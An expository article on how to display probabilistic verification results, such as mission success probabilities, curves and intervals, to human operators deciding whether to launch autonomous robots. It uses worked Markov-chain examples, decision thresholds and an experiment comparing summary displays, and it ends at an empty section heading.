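# Display design for communicating probabilistic verification results to human operators of autonomous systems

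## What a probabilistic verification result tells an operator

An autonomous system, such as a ground robot, a drone or a self-driving car, carries out a mission without a person steering it. The person who supervises it, called the operator, usually still decides whether the mission should begin, and may be able to change it, add resources or take over once it is running. Probabilistic verification methods help with this decision by using a model of the system and its surroundings to compute the probability that the system will meet a stated requirement. Display design concerns how to show that probability, and what to show beside it, so that the operator decides well. Few experiments have shown verification results to operators, so much of the evidence comes from related work on robots, decision aids and the display of probabilities.

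Lyons, Arkin and colleagues describe a typical case in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*. Two robots search a building for a biohazard, one advancing while the other waits, and obstacles may block their way. The mission succeeds only if it meets two measurable conditions, called performance criteria: both robots must end within a set distance of their goals, and the team must finish within a set time. If the computed probability of meeting these criteria is too low, the operator can call the mission off, or choose a different robot or other speed limits and run the verification again. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Performance Guarantees for Behavior-based Localization Missions* that poor judgments of what robots can do have caused many failures, and that emergency missions leave a narrow window of opportunity, so the operator's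 decision matters because there may be no second try.

Verification of ordinary software often gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a program can deadlock. Verification of a physical mission rarely can. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a bomb-disposal robot. Analyzing its program might establish that the robot has cut the power wire, but not whether the bomb has exploded. A useful model therefore has to include the environment, where wheels slip, sensors return noisy readings and unmapped obstacles appear, so the same program on the same route sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. O'Brien and Arkin, who report an experiment with three displays for such results in *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, describe the verification of robot missions as inherently probabilistic and warn that operators may misinterpret the results.

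Software can still convert a probability into a yes-or-no answer by comparing it with a threshold. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026), a tutorial for the verification tool Storm, describes whether the probability lies above or below a given threshold as the classical question. But someone has to set the threshold, and the right one depends on the mission's stakes.

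### A mission small enough to check by hand

The simplest model behind these calculations is the Markov chain, a set of states, such as "at the waypoint" or "failed", with a probability for each possible move from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. A typical query is "what is the probability of reaching the goal within time T?" Analysts write such queries in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, and a program called a model checker computes the answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms to the 1980s, when the aim was to show that randomised programs were correct. The later uses it surveys include mobile robots in offices and care homes, and underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

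Consider a robot that must drive to a waypoint and then reach a goal beyond it. It reaches the waypoint with probability 0.9; otherwise the mission has failed. From the waypoint, each attempt at the goal has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability 0.6, it misses in a way that permits another attempt with probability 0.3, and it fails for good with probability 0.1. The chance of success depends on how many attempts the operator allows:

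- one attempt: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- two attempts: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.70
- three attempts: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3² × 0.6) = 0.75
- no limit: 0.9 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.77

A limit on attempts works like a deadline. If the drive takes three minutes and each attempt takes one, the query returns 0.54 for T = 4 minutes, 0.70 for T = 5 and 0.75 for T = 6. If the criterion is a six-minute limit, 0.75 is the mission success probability, the computed chance that the mission meets all its performance criteria.

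The single figure of 0.75 does not show an operator that more time would help very little, since all further attempts together add only two percentage points. The remaining failures come from the drive (10 points) and from attempts that fail permanently (13 points). A robot certain to reach the waypoint would raise the six-minute figure to 0.83, four times the gain from removing the deadline.

The same model can also update the robot's chance of success during the mission, a use that researchers have explored with drone swarms. The chance rises from 0.75 to 0.83 when the robot arrives at the waypoint with three attempts left. It drops to 0.78 after one miss and to 0.60 after two. These updates rely on the assumption that the third attempt has the same odds as the first, which is too optimistic if the robot missed twice because its map is wrong.

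Many missions also involve choices, for instance between a short cluttered route and a long clear one. A Markov decision process models such choices by allowing several actions in a state, each with its own probabilities; a Markov chain is the special case with one choice per state. A Markov decision process has no single success probability until somebody fixes the rule for choosing actions, so model checkers report the highest or the lowest probability over all rules. The two can differ a good deal, and operators can easily misread the number if the display doesn't state which one it is.

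### Exact answers and estimates from simulation

Exact model checking, one of two ways to compute the probability from the model, solves equations. In the example, let x be the chance of eventual success from the waypoint. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and returns the robot to the waypoint with probability 0.3, so x = 0.6 + 0.3x, which gives x = 6/7, or about 0.857. Multiplying by 0.9 gives about 0.77. Tools such as Storm do the same for models with a great many states, using one equation per state. "Exact" means exact for the model, up to a stated numerical precision.

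The difficulty is the number of states. Volk and colleagues' running example is a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four trees of four fruits, has about 22,500. A robot's possible positions, headings, speeds and surroundings multiply in the same way, and the analyst must first divide these continuous quantities into discrete pieces.

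Statistical model checking avoids the equations. The software simulates the model many times and counts the successes. The price is sampling error, which a classical inequality controls. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) sets out the derivation. Okamoto proved in 1959 that after n runs the chance of an estimate exceeding the true probability by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Errors can go either way, so the analyst doubles this and requires the result to be no larger than δ, the accepted risk of a miss. Solving for n gives

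n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. The numerator is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the denominator is 0.0008, so 4,612 runs are needed. Halving the margin to one point takes about four times as many, 18,445. The formula does not depend on the size of the model, so simulation remains practical when solving the equations is not. Kwiatkowska and colleagues add that simulation works particularly well for models without choices and for properties with a time limit, and many mission queries are of that kind.

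The model checker PRISM offers a method of this type, in which the user sets the margin, the confidence or the number of samples. It also offers a method that builds a confidence interval around the estimate. With this second method, if the user asks whether the probability exceeds a threshold and the threshold falls inside the interval, PRISM returns no value. Operators would therefore get no verdict when the decision is closest. For example, an operator who needs a probability of at least 0.75 would get no verdict if the estimate were 0.74 give or take 0.02.

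Physical runs are harder to carry out in large numbers than simulated ones. Lyons and colleagues ran 100 physical trials for the two-robot search, and for that number the same formula gives a margin of about 14 percentage points. Trials on that scale can reveal a large error in a prediction, but they cannot confirm that the prediction is accurate to within a few points.

### How VIPARS computes a curve

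Teams at Fordham University and Georgia Tech developed the verification tool VIPARS in work for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and O'Brien and Arkin built their display experiment around its results. VIPARS deals with the growth in the number of states by not listing them. *Performance Verification for Behavior-Based Robot Missions* (2015) describes the main step, which is to turn verification into a filtering problem for a Bayesian network. The software starts with a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity and carries these distributions forward step by step to the end of the mission.

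A designer first draws the mission in a graphical toolkit, MissionLab, as a diagram of behaviours (go to a point, turn, stop) and the events that switch between them. The designer then picks ready-made models of the robot, its sensors and the environment, and enters the performance criteria. VIPARS translates the program into a formal language and joins it to the models. It then extracts flow functions by analysing the combination without running it. A flow function is a formula that gives a variable's value after one cycle of the robot and its environment from the values before that cycle. The main part of the formula for position is the old position plus speed times heading times the length of the time step.

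Speed and heading have errors, which the researchers measured on the physical robot, so each term in that formula is a random variable. VIPARS stores each one as a weighted mixture of bell curves. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can represent a robot that has swerved around an obstacle in some possible runs and met no obstacle in others. Adding a movement to a position combines their distributions into a wider one. The probability of meeting the position criterion is the share of the position distribution that lies within R metres of the goal after the last cycle.

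The calculation yields this share for every R at once. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Establishing A-Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions that include Localization Software*, stress that the output is a set of distributions and graphs rather than a single yes or no. One graph plots the probability of ending within R metres against R, and another plots the probability of finishing within T seconds against T. The researchers divide each curve into three regions: certain failure at the strict end, where the computed probability is 0; certain success at the lenient end, where it is 1; and an uncertain region between them. In the two-robot search, a radius of 0.5 metres or less meant certain failure, a radius of 2.0 metres or more meant certain success, and a radius of 1.2 metres gave a probability of 0.52.

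Lyons and colleagues advise operators to avoid criteria in the uncertain region, or to alter the mission until the criteria fall in the region of certain success. This is reasonable where a small change of robot or speed limit is enough. As a general rule, it ignores much of the information in the result, because missions rated 0.95 and 0.05 are both "uncertain". The robot in the worked example could never leave that region, however many attempts it had, but an operator might still be right to launch it.

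Another difficulty is that the two outer regions are labeled "High Confidence (Unsuccessful)" and "High Confidence (Successful)", although a computed probability of 0 or 1 can still be wrong. The 2017 paper also describes these regions as having almost no verification error, but an operator cannot observe that error before the mission because measuring it requires comparing the prediction with real runs.

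The researchers compared VIPARS's predictions with real runs, and the two universities kept their results from each other until both had finished. For the two-robot search, 100 real runs agreed well with the prediction. Where VIPARS first gave a success probability of 1, the robots had succeeded 99% of the time. Most of the disagreement was in the uncertain region. The gap was much larger in a later single-robot mission with a time limit of 415 seconds, where VIPARS predicted a success probability of 0.18 and the robot succeeded in 76% of 50 trials. The margin of error for 50 trials is about 19 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. An operator who believed the prediction would have cancelled a mission that usually succeeded. Lyons and colleagues found that VIPARS predicts position much better than time, which it represents only as a count of cycles.

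### The chance of success and confidence in the model

The mission success probability accounts for chance events included in the model, such as slips, misses and obstacles. Model confidence is how far the computed probability can be trusted, given errors in the model and its inputs. In the worked example, suppose that an attempt at the goal really succeeds with probability 0.5 and fails permanently with probability 0.2, instead of the modelled 0.6 and 0.1. The three-attempt mission success probability then falls from 0.75 to 0.63, but this error can't be detected from the original calculation. An analyst who simulated the wrong model 4,612 times would get an estimate close to 0.75, accurate to two points "with 95% confidence", and still be about 12 points from the truth, because the 95% covers only sampling error in the simulation.

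An error of this size is easy to make. An engineer who saw 60 successes in 100 test attempts would naturally enter 0.6 into the model, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the true success rate runs from just under 0.50 to 0.70.

Calibration is the usual test of whether stated probabilities deserve trust. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the missions it rates at 80% succeed. Checking this requires a record of many predictions and outcomes. The VIPARS trials compared predictions with repeated runs of a few missions, which provides evidence about those missions but little about the next one. Good calibration is also not enough. If 70% of all missions succeed, a tool that printed 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help an operator tell which missions are likely to succeed and which are likely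 to fail.

Recent verification research tries to include some of the uncertainty about the model in the result. In an interval model, each uncertain move has a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the model checker computes the worst and best outcomes those ranges allow. If the robot's chance per attempt is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the chance of a retry is fixed at 0.3, the three-attempt result becomes an interval from 0.63 to 0.75. Standard tools now support such models, and the 2026 Storm tutorial covers them alongside ordinary ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe them as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance.

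Verification results for systems that rely on cameras and neural networks need intervals because nobody can derive from first principles how often a network will miss an obstacle. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated car that brakes when its object detector recognises an obstacle ahead. They sorted 181,000 detector outputs by distance to the obcstacle, computed a confidence interval for the detection rate in each distance band, and widened each interval to allow for changes in the rate within the band. In 500 simulated runs with the braking system on, the car crashed 330 times, so the true chance of a safe stop was around 0.34. The interval from their full method contained the true value at every band width they tried, while the results from models that treated the observed detection rates as exact never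 did. The full method gives wider intervals, however, and these were very cautious when the distance bands were broad.

An interval of this kind still assumes that the mission takes place in the conditions where the engineers collected their data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) quantifies that assumption separately. It gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, together with a level of confidence that the model behind the bound fits the new environment. This confidence is calculated by comparing new data with the ranges in the model.

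One study tested a simulated agent that steers to a waypoint using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. From the usual starting point, the verified probability of arriving safely within 100 steps was at least 0.69. Every further run under the original conditions succeeded, and the confidence that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. The researchers then added a constant bias to the estimates. Across ten biased environments, the success rate fell from 51% to 3%, and the confidence that the model fitted was zero in all ten. The verified range, computed from data collected before the bias was added, was 0.58 to 1.00. An operator who saw only that range would have had no reason to hold the agent back.

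The separation was so clean partly because the researchers excluded environments with smaller shifts, which they could not classify either way. The reported confidence is the median over the model's regions, while their formal guarantee applies to their most conservative method.

In the same experiments, the verified lower bound on the probability was 0.036 when the researchers divided the agent's world into squares one unit wide, and 0.9998 when they used squares half a unit wide. The agent and its task were the same in both cases. A low bound can therefore result from either a dangerous mission or a coarse model, and an operator cannot tell which from the number alone.

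### The forms a result can take

Verification software can therefore hand a display several different things. The table shows them for the robot with the six-minute limit.

| Form of result | Worked example | What an operator cannot read from it |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.75 | The effect of a longer or shorter limit; model confidence |
| One number per criterion | 0.90 for reaching the waypoint; 0.83 for then reaching the goal in three attempts | The overall chance, without further calculation |
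| A curve | 0.54 at four minutes, 0.70 at five, 0.75 at six, levelling off at 0.77 | Model confidence |
| An interval | 0.63 to 0.75 | Which values in the range are more likely; whether the mission fits the model at all |

A summary display reduces the result to one number, bar, symbol or phrase. A full-result display shows how the probability changes over a range of criterion values, as the VIPARS curves do. A display can also combine forms, such as a curve with a band around it that shows uncertainty about the model.

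Separate probabilities for separate criteria need the most care. The two figures in the table can be multiplied to give 0.75 because the second already assumes that the robot has reached the waypoint. Probabilities for position and time usually cannot be combined this way. If a mission has a 0.8 probability of ending close enough to the goal and a 0.8 probability of finishing in time, the probability of both is 0.64 only if the two are independent. Depending on how they are related, it can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

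Lyons and colleagues computed the joint probability directly for the two-robot search and plotted it against both limits. With the radius held at 1.2 metres, the probability rises to 0.52 as the time limit increases, then levels off. An operator can see from the graph that a later deadline will not help, and that the mission needs either a larger radius or more accurate robots.

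## What decision theory says the display must convey

To decide whether to launch, an operator who sees a 0.75 probability of mission success also needs to know how much success would be worth, how bad failure would be, and what would happen if the robot stayed where it is. Decision theory combines these into a decision threshold, the probability of success above which launching is better than the alternative. A display helps with this choice only if it can move the operator's estimate of that probability across the threshold.

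### The decision threshold

Let V be the gain from a successful mission, L the loss from a failed one, and D the value of deferring, which covers whatever happens instead, such as waiting or sending a human team. If the mission succeeds with probability p, launching is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. This exceeds D when

p > (D + L) / (V + L).

If V = 100, L = 250 and D = 0, in any unit, the threshold is 250/350, or 0.714. The robot in the worked example succeeds with probability 0.70 if the operator allows two attempts and 0.75 with three. Launching is worth −5 on average with two attempts and +12.5 with three, so the operator should defer if allowing two attempts and launch if allowing three.

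The value of deferring can change both answers. If deferring has a value of 50 because a human team could do the job, the threshold rises to 0.857 and the robot should stay behind no matter how many attempts it has. If deferring has a value of −60 because a chemical leak would spread during the delay, the threshold falls to 0.543 and the robot should go even with two attempts. Verification software has no information about human teams or leaks. A display that prints "launch" therefore relies on some values of V, L and D, even if its designer never wrote them down.

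### What a display can change

Suppose an operator already puts the chance of success at about 0.80 and intends to launch. A display that shows 0.95 may reassure the operator but doesn't change the decision, whereas one that shows 0.70 does.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect by defining the value of a visualization as the rise in expected payoff when an ideal decision-maker can see it. Suppose half of all missions allow two attempts and half allow three, and the operator cannot tell which kind today's mission is. Without a display, the average chance is 0.725, just above the threshold, so the best policy is to launch every time, for an average payoff of 3.75. With a display that shows 0.70 or 0.75, the operator launches only the three-attempt missions and averages 6.25, so the display is worth 2.5 per mission.

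If the display replaces the number with the symbols from one of O'Brien and Arkin's summary displays (a thumbs up for success, a thumbs down for failure and a question mark for uncertain results), both kinds of mission get the question mark. The operator goes back to launching every time, so the symbol is worth nothing. Better artwork or training could not help, because the display no longer shows the difference between 0.70 and 0.75.

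The value lost by showing symbols instead of the exact number depends on the mix of missions. If success chances of 0, 0.70, 0.75 and 1 are equally common, the exact number is worth 28.1 per mission and the three symbols are worth 26.9, about 96% as much. Most of the gain comes from launching the certain successes and stopping the certain failures, and the symbols identify both. The loss is larger when the uncertain missions have widely different chances of success. If the question mark covers chances of 0.05 and 0.95 equally often, the operator should defer whenever it appears, and gives up 82.5 on each mission whose true chance was 0.95.

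A designer could instead use two symbols, with the boundary at 0.714. That would lose nothing for this decision, but the boundary would be wrong if the stakes changed, whereas a number works for any stakes.

### Criteria need a joint figure

The p in the formula is the joint probability of meeting every criterion, and the separate probabilities for each criterion usually do not determine it. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give the limits, which Fréchet proved in 1935 to be the best possible. For two events with probabilities a and b, the joint probability is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. If the robot ends close enough to its goal with probability 0.9 and finishes in time with probability 0.8, the probability that it does both is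 between 0.7 and 0.8.

| How the two criteria are related | Joint probability | Average value of launching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of failure never coincide | 0.70 | −5 | Defer |
| Independent | 0.72 | +2 | Launch |
| Every run that misses the goal is also late | 0.80 | +30 | Launch |

Knowing whether the dependence is positive or negative is sometimes enough to decide. Ferson and colleagues show that if two events can only be positively dependent, the lower limit on their joint probability rises to the product of their probabilities. Wheel slip could create positive dependence by both throwing the robot off course and delaying it. The joint probability would then lie between 0.72 and 0.80, and the operator should launch. But the dependence could also be negative, for example if the robot ends closest to its goal in the runs where it spends longest correcting its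 position. The range would then be 0.70 to 0.72, which contains the threshold.

Some verification queries are designed to produce a separate figure for each property. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether one way of controlling a system can give each property at least its own required probability. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, call this kind of requirement conjunctive and contrast it with a joint requirement, under which the same run must satisfy every objective. They note that under a conjunctive requirement, the successful runs for different objectives may not overlap, so a robot could meet each of two objectives in half its runs but never meet both in the same run.

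The problem is worse when there is a choice of actions because, as Etessami and colleagues point out, a high probability for one property may force a low probability for another. Suppose driving slowly gives a 0.90 probability of meeting the position requirement and a 0.50 probability of meeting the time requirement, while driving fast gives 0.60 and 0.80. A display of the best figure for each requirement would show 0.90 and 0.80, although neither way of driving achieves both figures and the probability of meeting both requirements cannot exceed 0.60.

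The analyst can avoid these problems by using the software to compute the probability of the combined requirement. The display should still show the separate figures beside it. O'Brien and Arkin observe that a combined figure spares the operator a mental calculation but hides potential causes of failure, which an operator needs to know to improve the mission.

### When an interval contains the threshold

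The interval model of the robot put the three-attempt result between 0.63 and 0.75. Launching is worth about −30 at the bottom of the interval and +12.5 at the top, so the interval alone does not determine whether to launch.

One response is to average the possible values, weighted by how likely they are. Howard (1988) argued in *Uncertainty about Probability* that logical consistency requires this for a single event when no further information is available. If all values in the interval are equally likely, the average is 0.69 and the operator should defer. If only the two ends are possible, the operator should launch if the upper end is more than about 70% likely. An interval doesn't include these weights, so an operator who sees only its ends has to supply them.

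The display must convey more than the average success probability when one modelling error affects several launches. Suppose an operator sends two robots and can tolerate losing one but not both. If each is known to succeed with probability 0.69, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is about 0.10. If instead both robots share a success probability that is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.98, the average is still 0.69, but the chance of losing both is 0.18.

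A worst-case rule, which needs no weights, selects the action whose lowest expected value is highest. Troffaes, in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), describes this rule, called Γ-maximin, as the best one can do in a game against nature. Here it favours deferring, with a value of 0, over launching, whose lowest expected value is −30. If the expected value of deferring could be as low as −60, the same rule would favour launching, so the operator needs a range for deferring too. Troffaes also covers rules that can leave more than one acceptable action. Interval dominance, for example, rules out an action only if its highest expected value is below another action's lowest, and in the robot's case it rules out neither launching nor deferring.

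Verification tools often apply a worst-case rule before the operator sees the result. The method in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) chooses the actions that maximise the probability of success under the least favourable values in the model's intervals, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also treats interval uncertainty as an adversary. The display should label the resulting probability as a lower bound, because an operator who mistakes it for a best estimate may subtract a safety margin from a figure that is already conservative. A coarse grid can also produce a very low bound, as in the waypoint experiment by Peper and colleagues, and an operator who applied a worst-case rule would then cancel the mission because of the grid.

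Sometimes the operator should find out more before choosing. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.63 or 0.75, the operator who must choose now defers and gets 0. Tests that revealed the true figure would allow a launch whenever it is 0.75, which is half the time, for an average gain of 6.25. The tests are worth running if the testing and the delay together reduce the payoff by less than 6.25.

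Pauker and Kassirer worked out a general version for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor withholds treatment below one threshold, treats above a higher one and orders a test in between, and both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks. Suppose the robot's operator has a scout drone that costs 20 to send and reveals for certain whether the mission would succeed. Sending it first is worth 100p − 20, which is better than deferring when p is above 0.20 and better than launching at once when p is below 0.92. The operator should therefore send the drone at both 0.70 and 0.75, and a three-symbol display with boundaries at 0.20 and 0.92 would support the decision as well as the exact probability would. A real scout would make mistakes, which would narrow the range where sending it is best.

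### Decisions that need more than one number

If the criteria and stakes are fixed and the only choice is to launch or defer, one trustworthy joint probability is enough, because it already accounts for the spread of possible finishing times. In a related example from Hullman (2016), *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, a traveller who only wants to know which of two buses will come first can manage with the expected arrival times, but needs the distribution to work out the chance that a bus comes within five minutes.

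An operator who sees only average times can choose the robot less likely to meet a deadline. Suppose one robot takes five minutes on average with a standard deviation of two minutes, and another takes five and a half with a standard deviation of half a minute. If the times are normally distributed, the first robot meets a six-minute limit with probability 0.69 and the second with probability 0.84. Wu and colleagues construct an extreme case, in which someone must decide whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, so displaying it alone doesn't help with the decision, even though the forecast's spread varies enough for the chance of freezing to range from under 1% to about 16%.

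Operators who can change the criterion need a display that shows the full result. In the worked example, the third attempt takes one more minute and turns a mission that should not go ahead into one worth 12.5. That minute is therefore worth up to 12.5 to the operator, while all further minutes together are worth only about 7.

A single probability is also insufficient when some failures are worse than others. Suppose a mission succeeds with probability 0.70 for a gain of 100, arrives late with probability 0.20 at a loss of 20, and destroys the robot with probability 0.10 at a loss of 250. The expected value of launching is 70 − 4 − 25 = 41. The threshold formula gave −5 because it assigns a loss of 250 to every failure.

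### How to score a display

If the stakes are explicit, an experimenter can score displays by the quality of the decisions people make with them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that participants must then receive enough information, including the payoffs, to work out the best choice in principle. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

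The score should be the expected payoff of the choice, regardless of the outcome. Under the stakes above, an operator who launches at a success probability of 0.75 has chosen correctly even if the robot is lost, while launching at 0.30 is a mistake even if the mission succeeds.

Wu and colleagues add two reference points, the payoffs of an ideal decision-maker without the display and with it. For the even mix of two-attempt and three-attempt missions these are 3.75 and 6.25, so participants who average 5 have achieved half of the possible gain from the display. Leaving out the lower reference point can make a display look much better than it is. In an experiment on bus arrivals, Fernandes and colleagues reported that half of the decisions made with one dot display earned more than 95% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that a single well-chosen departure time, used without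 any display, would earn between 90% and 96% of that payoff, depending on the scenario. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), participants chose bids with the help of charts of competing bids. Comparing the charts only with each other would have hidden the fact that participants did worse with every chart than an ideal bidder would have done without one.

Expected payoff can also help locate the error. Hullman and colleagues separate four sources of loss: wrong initial beliefs, misreading the display, failing to update on it, and choosing badly from the resulting belief. Wu and colleagues reanalysed a fantasy sports experiment in which participants could pay 1 million to add a player and win 3.17 million if their team scored enough. The team's chance without the player was 50%, so V = 2.17, L = 1 and D = 1.585, and the threshold formula gives 0.815. Participants' hiring decisions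 earned close to the maximum, but decisions based on their stated probabilities would have earned less. After a statistical correction, the stated probabilities contained much of the information in the charts. Participants had read the charts but had trouble reporting what they read, so errors on a questionnaire are weak evidence that a display will cause operators to make bad launch decisions.

Preference and confidence are even weaker evidence. Hullman warns that mental shortcuts can make people confident in their answers. A participant who always picks the robot with the shorter average time would feel sure, and would score well in any experiment where the faster robot is also more likely to meet the limit. Hullman therefore advises experimenters to include cases where the likely shortcuts fail, and to consider a control group that sees no uncertainty information.

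### Stakes that operators cannot price

One objection is that if nobody can supply V and L, there is no threshold, and all the scoring above depends on invented numbers. O'Brien and Arkin presented their participants with missions that put lives at risk, and they describe such losses as difficult to quantify. They also did not treat any choice as correct when the chance of success was 30% or 70%.

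When D is 0, however, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm of failure to the benefit of success, which is 2.5 in the example. An operator can set the threshold directly by stating the lowest chance of success at which they would send the robot. Someone who would launch at 0.9 but not at 0.8 is treating failure as between four and nine times as bad as success is good. Medicine already separates setting the threshold from estimating the probability. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* explains that the physician only has to assess the probability of disease and compare it with a predetermined threshold. An organisation that runs robots could likewise agree on a threshold before an emergency, when there is time to debate it.

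Another way is to vary the threshold and see whether the choice changes. With D at 0, a mission rated at 0.95 is worth launching unless failure is more than 19 times as bad as success is good, so many disagreements about the stakes will not change the decision. For a mission rated at 0.75, the limit is 3 times. If the people responsible give estimates of this ratio ranging from 2 to 4, they disagree about whether to launch, and a more precise probability will not resolve the disagreement.

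Experimenters can also use elicited stakes. Hullman and colleagues suggest an exploratory study to learn the values that apply in a setting, followed by an experiment that gives those values to new participants. They concede that applying results from such an artificial world to a real one is always a leap of faith. This is especially true when a payoff of a few dollars stands in for the loss of a life.

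The objection is partly right, because people may give different thresholds depending on how an interviewer words the question, and they may forget the alternative. An operator who refuses to send a robot below 0.99 may not have considered that sending people instead also risks lives, which lowers D and therefore the threshold. The interviewer has to describe what deferring means. O'Brien and Arkin's participants chose between the robot and a human team but had only limited information about the team's performance and risk.

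## An experiment with three summaries shown before a mission

O'Brien and Arkin tested whether a summary of a VIPARS result helps people decide faster and more accurately than the full result alone. Each participant sat at a laptop, read about a high-risk mission, ran the verification and then chose either to send the robot or to leave the job to a human team. Participants could not swap the robot or change its program.

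### The four displays

All participants could open a full-result display with two VIPARS curves, one for distance from the goal and one for time taken. The display showed one curve at a time, and participants switched between them. A dashed line showed the limit chosen for the mission. The horizontal axis ran from zero to twice that limit, so the line was in the middle. Colours marked the ranges where the computed probability was 0% or 100%.

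Of the four groups, the control group had only the curves. The other three also had a summary display and could switch from it to the curves at will. The summary combined both criteria into one mission success probability at the chosen limits. One group saw this probability as a number, another saw it as a bar, and the third saw a green thumbs up, a red thumbs down or a question mark.

O'Brien and Arkin chose the bar because earlier research on graphs had found that people read positions along a common scale more accurately than other graphical features. They thought the symbols suited VIPARS because its predictions between 0% and 100% usually deserve little confidence. The summaries differ in specificity as well as format, with the number the most exact and the symbols the least. If one summary had proved more effective than another, the experiment could not have shown whether format or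 specificity was responsible.

### The missions and the hypotheses

Each participant judged five missions. Two had a 100% chance of success and one had no chance. The other two had chances of 70% and 30%, with low confidence in the verification itself. The written description of each mission gave the robot's task, the risks, the limits on time or distance, and a little about how a human team would perform.

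The software recorded the choice, the time from running the verification to deciding, and the time spent on the full results. Participants also rated, from 1 to 9, their confidence that the mission would succeed and their confidence that they had decided correctly.

The researchers had three hypotheses:

- Summaries would make people faster, and more accurate on the clear-cut missions.
- The number, the bar and the symbols would give people a similar understanding of the chance of success, so choices on the two uncertain missions would not depend on which summary they saw.
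- A more specific summary would make people more confident in their decisions, because a precise figure looks more certain than a vague one.

The researchers tested 45 people, each of whom first worked through a tutorial and a practice mission. They excluded two who failed a test for colour blindness and two who carried information over from one mission to the next. The remaining 41 had an average age of 24. A supervisor sat nearby to answer questions but could not see the screen, and the researchers did not count the time spent on questions.

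### Fewer wrong choices, but no faster decisions

For the clear-cut missions, a wrong choice meant launching the mission that could not succeed or turning down one that was certain to.

| Display | People | Wrong choices, clear-cut missions | Launched at 70% | Launched at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and curves | 10 | 2 of 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Bar and curves | 11 | 0 of 33 | 8 | 5 |
| Symbols and curves | 11 | 1 of 33 | 8 | 6 |
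| Curves only (control) | 9 | 5 of 27 | 7 | 7 |

The control group chose wrongly 19% of the time, compared with 3% (3 of 96) for the groups with a summary. O'Brien and Arkin applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the one observed, and obtained p = 0.026. That test compared all four displays, but the first hypothesis is better tested by comparing the control group with everyone who had a summary. The same test on those two groups gives p of about 0.013.

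The researchers attribute the extra errors to people misreading the curves or combining the two criteria wrongly. The second mistake is easy to make with this display, because a participant who saw a good position curve and never switched to the time curve would not know if the robot had no chance of meeting its time limit, and so no chance of success. The summary prevents this by giving the joint probability. The benefit may therefore have come from the joint probability rather than from the simpler presentation. If so, a single curve of the joint probability, which no group was shown, might have worked equally well.

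Total decision time did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.688), and the control group was the fastest on average. The groups did differ in how long they looked at the full results, but only the group shown the number spent significantly less time on them than the control group, 32 seconds compared with 57. The control group had nothing else to look at, so 57 seconds was also its total decision time. The group shown the number took at least as long in total, so its members must have spent about 25 seconds or more on the summary.

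Confidence in the decision did not differ significantly between displays for any of the five missions; the smallest p-value was 0.09. O'Brien and Arkin do not report the same analysis for confidence in the mission. Analyzing that rating would have tested their third hypothesis more directly, because the hypothesis concerns how certain the verification result appears.

### Launching at a 30% chance of success

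At a 70% chance of success, 29 of the 41 participants launched. At 30%, 23 did. The launch rate fell by only 15 percentage points when the chance of success fell by 40. The experiment doesn't establish that participants were more willing to launch at 70%, because the difference of six people would be statistically significant on a standard test for paired choices only if nobody launched at 30% but not at 70%.

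Launching at 30% could be the right decision if sending the human team was dangerous enough to put the decision threshold below 0.30. The two missions also had different stories, so the stakes may have favoured the robot more in one than in the other. Participants had been warned that the verification deserved little confidence in both cases, so some may have ignored the percentage. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing different participants different probabilities for the same mission and stating the payoffs.

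At 30%, the control group launched most often, with seven of nine people launching compared with 16 of the 32 who saw a summary. A plausible reason is that two independent criteria with a 55% chance each have a joint probability of about 30%, but a person who looks at the curves separately may think the mission has a roughly even chance of success. With so few people, though, chance would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. If the gap is real, it matters more than the errors on the clear-cut missions, because an operator is more likely to need help with an uncertain mission than with an impossible one.

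### How far to trust the comparisons

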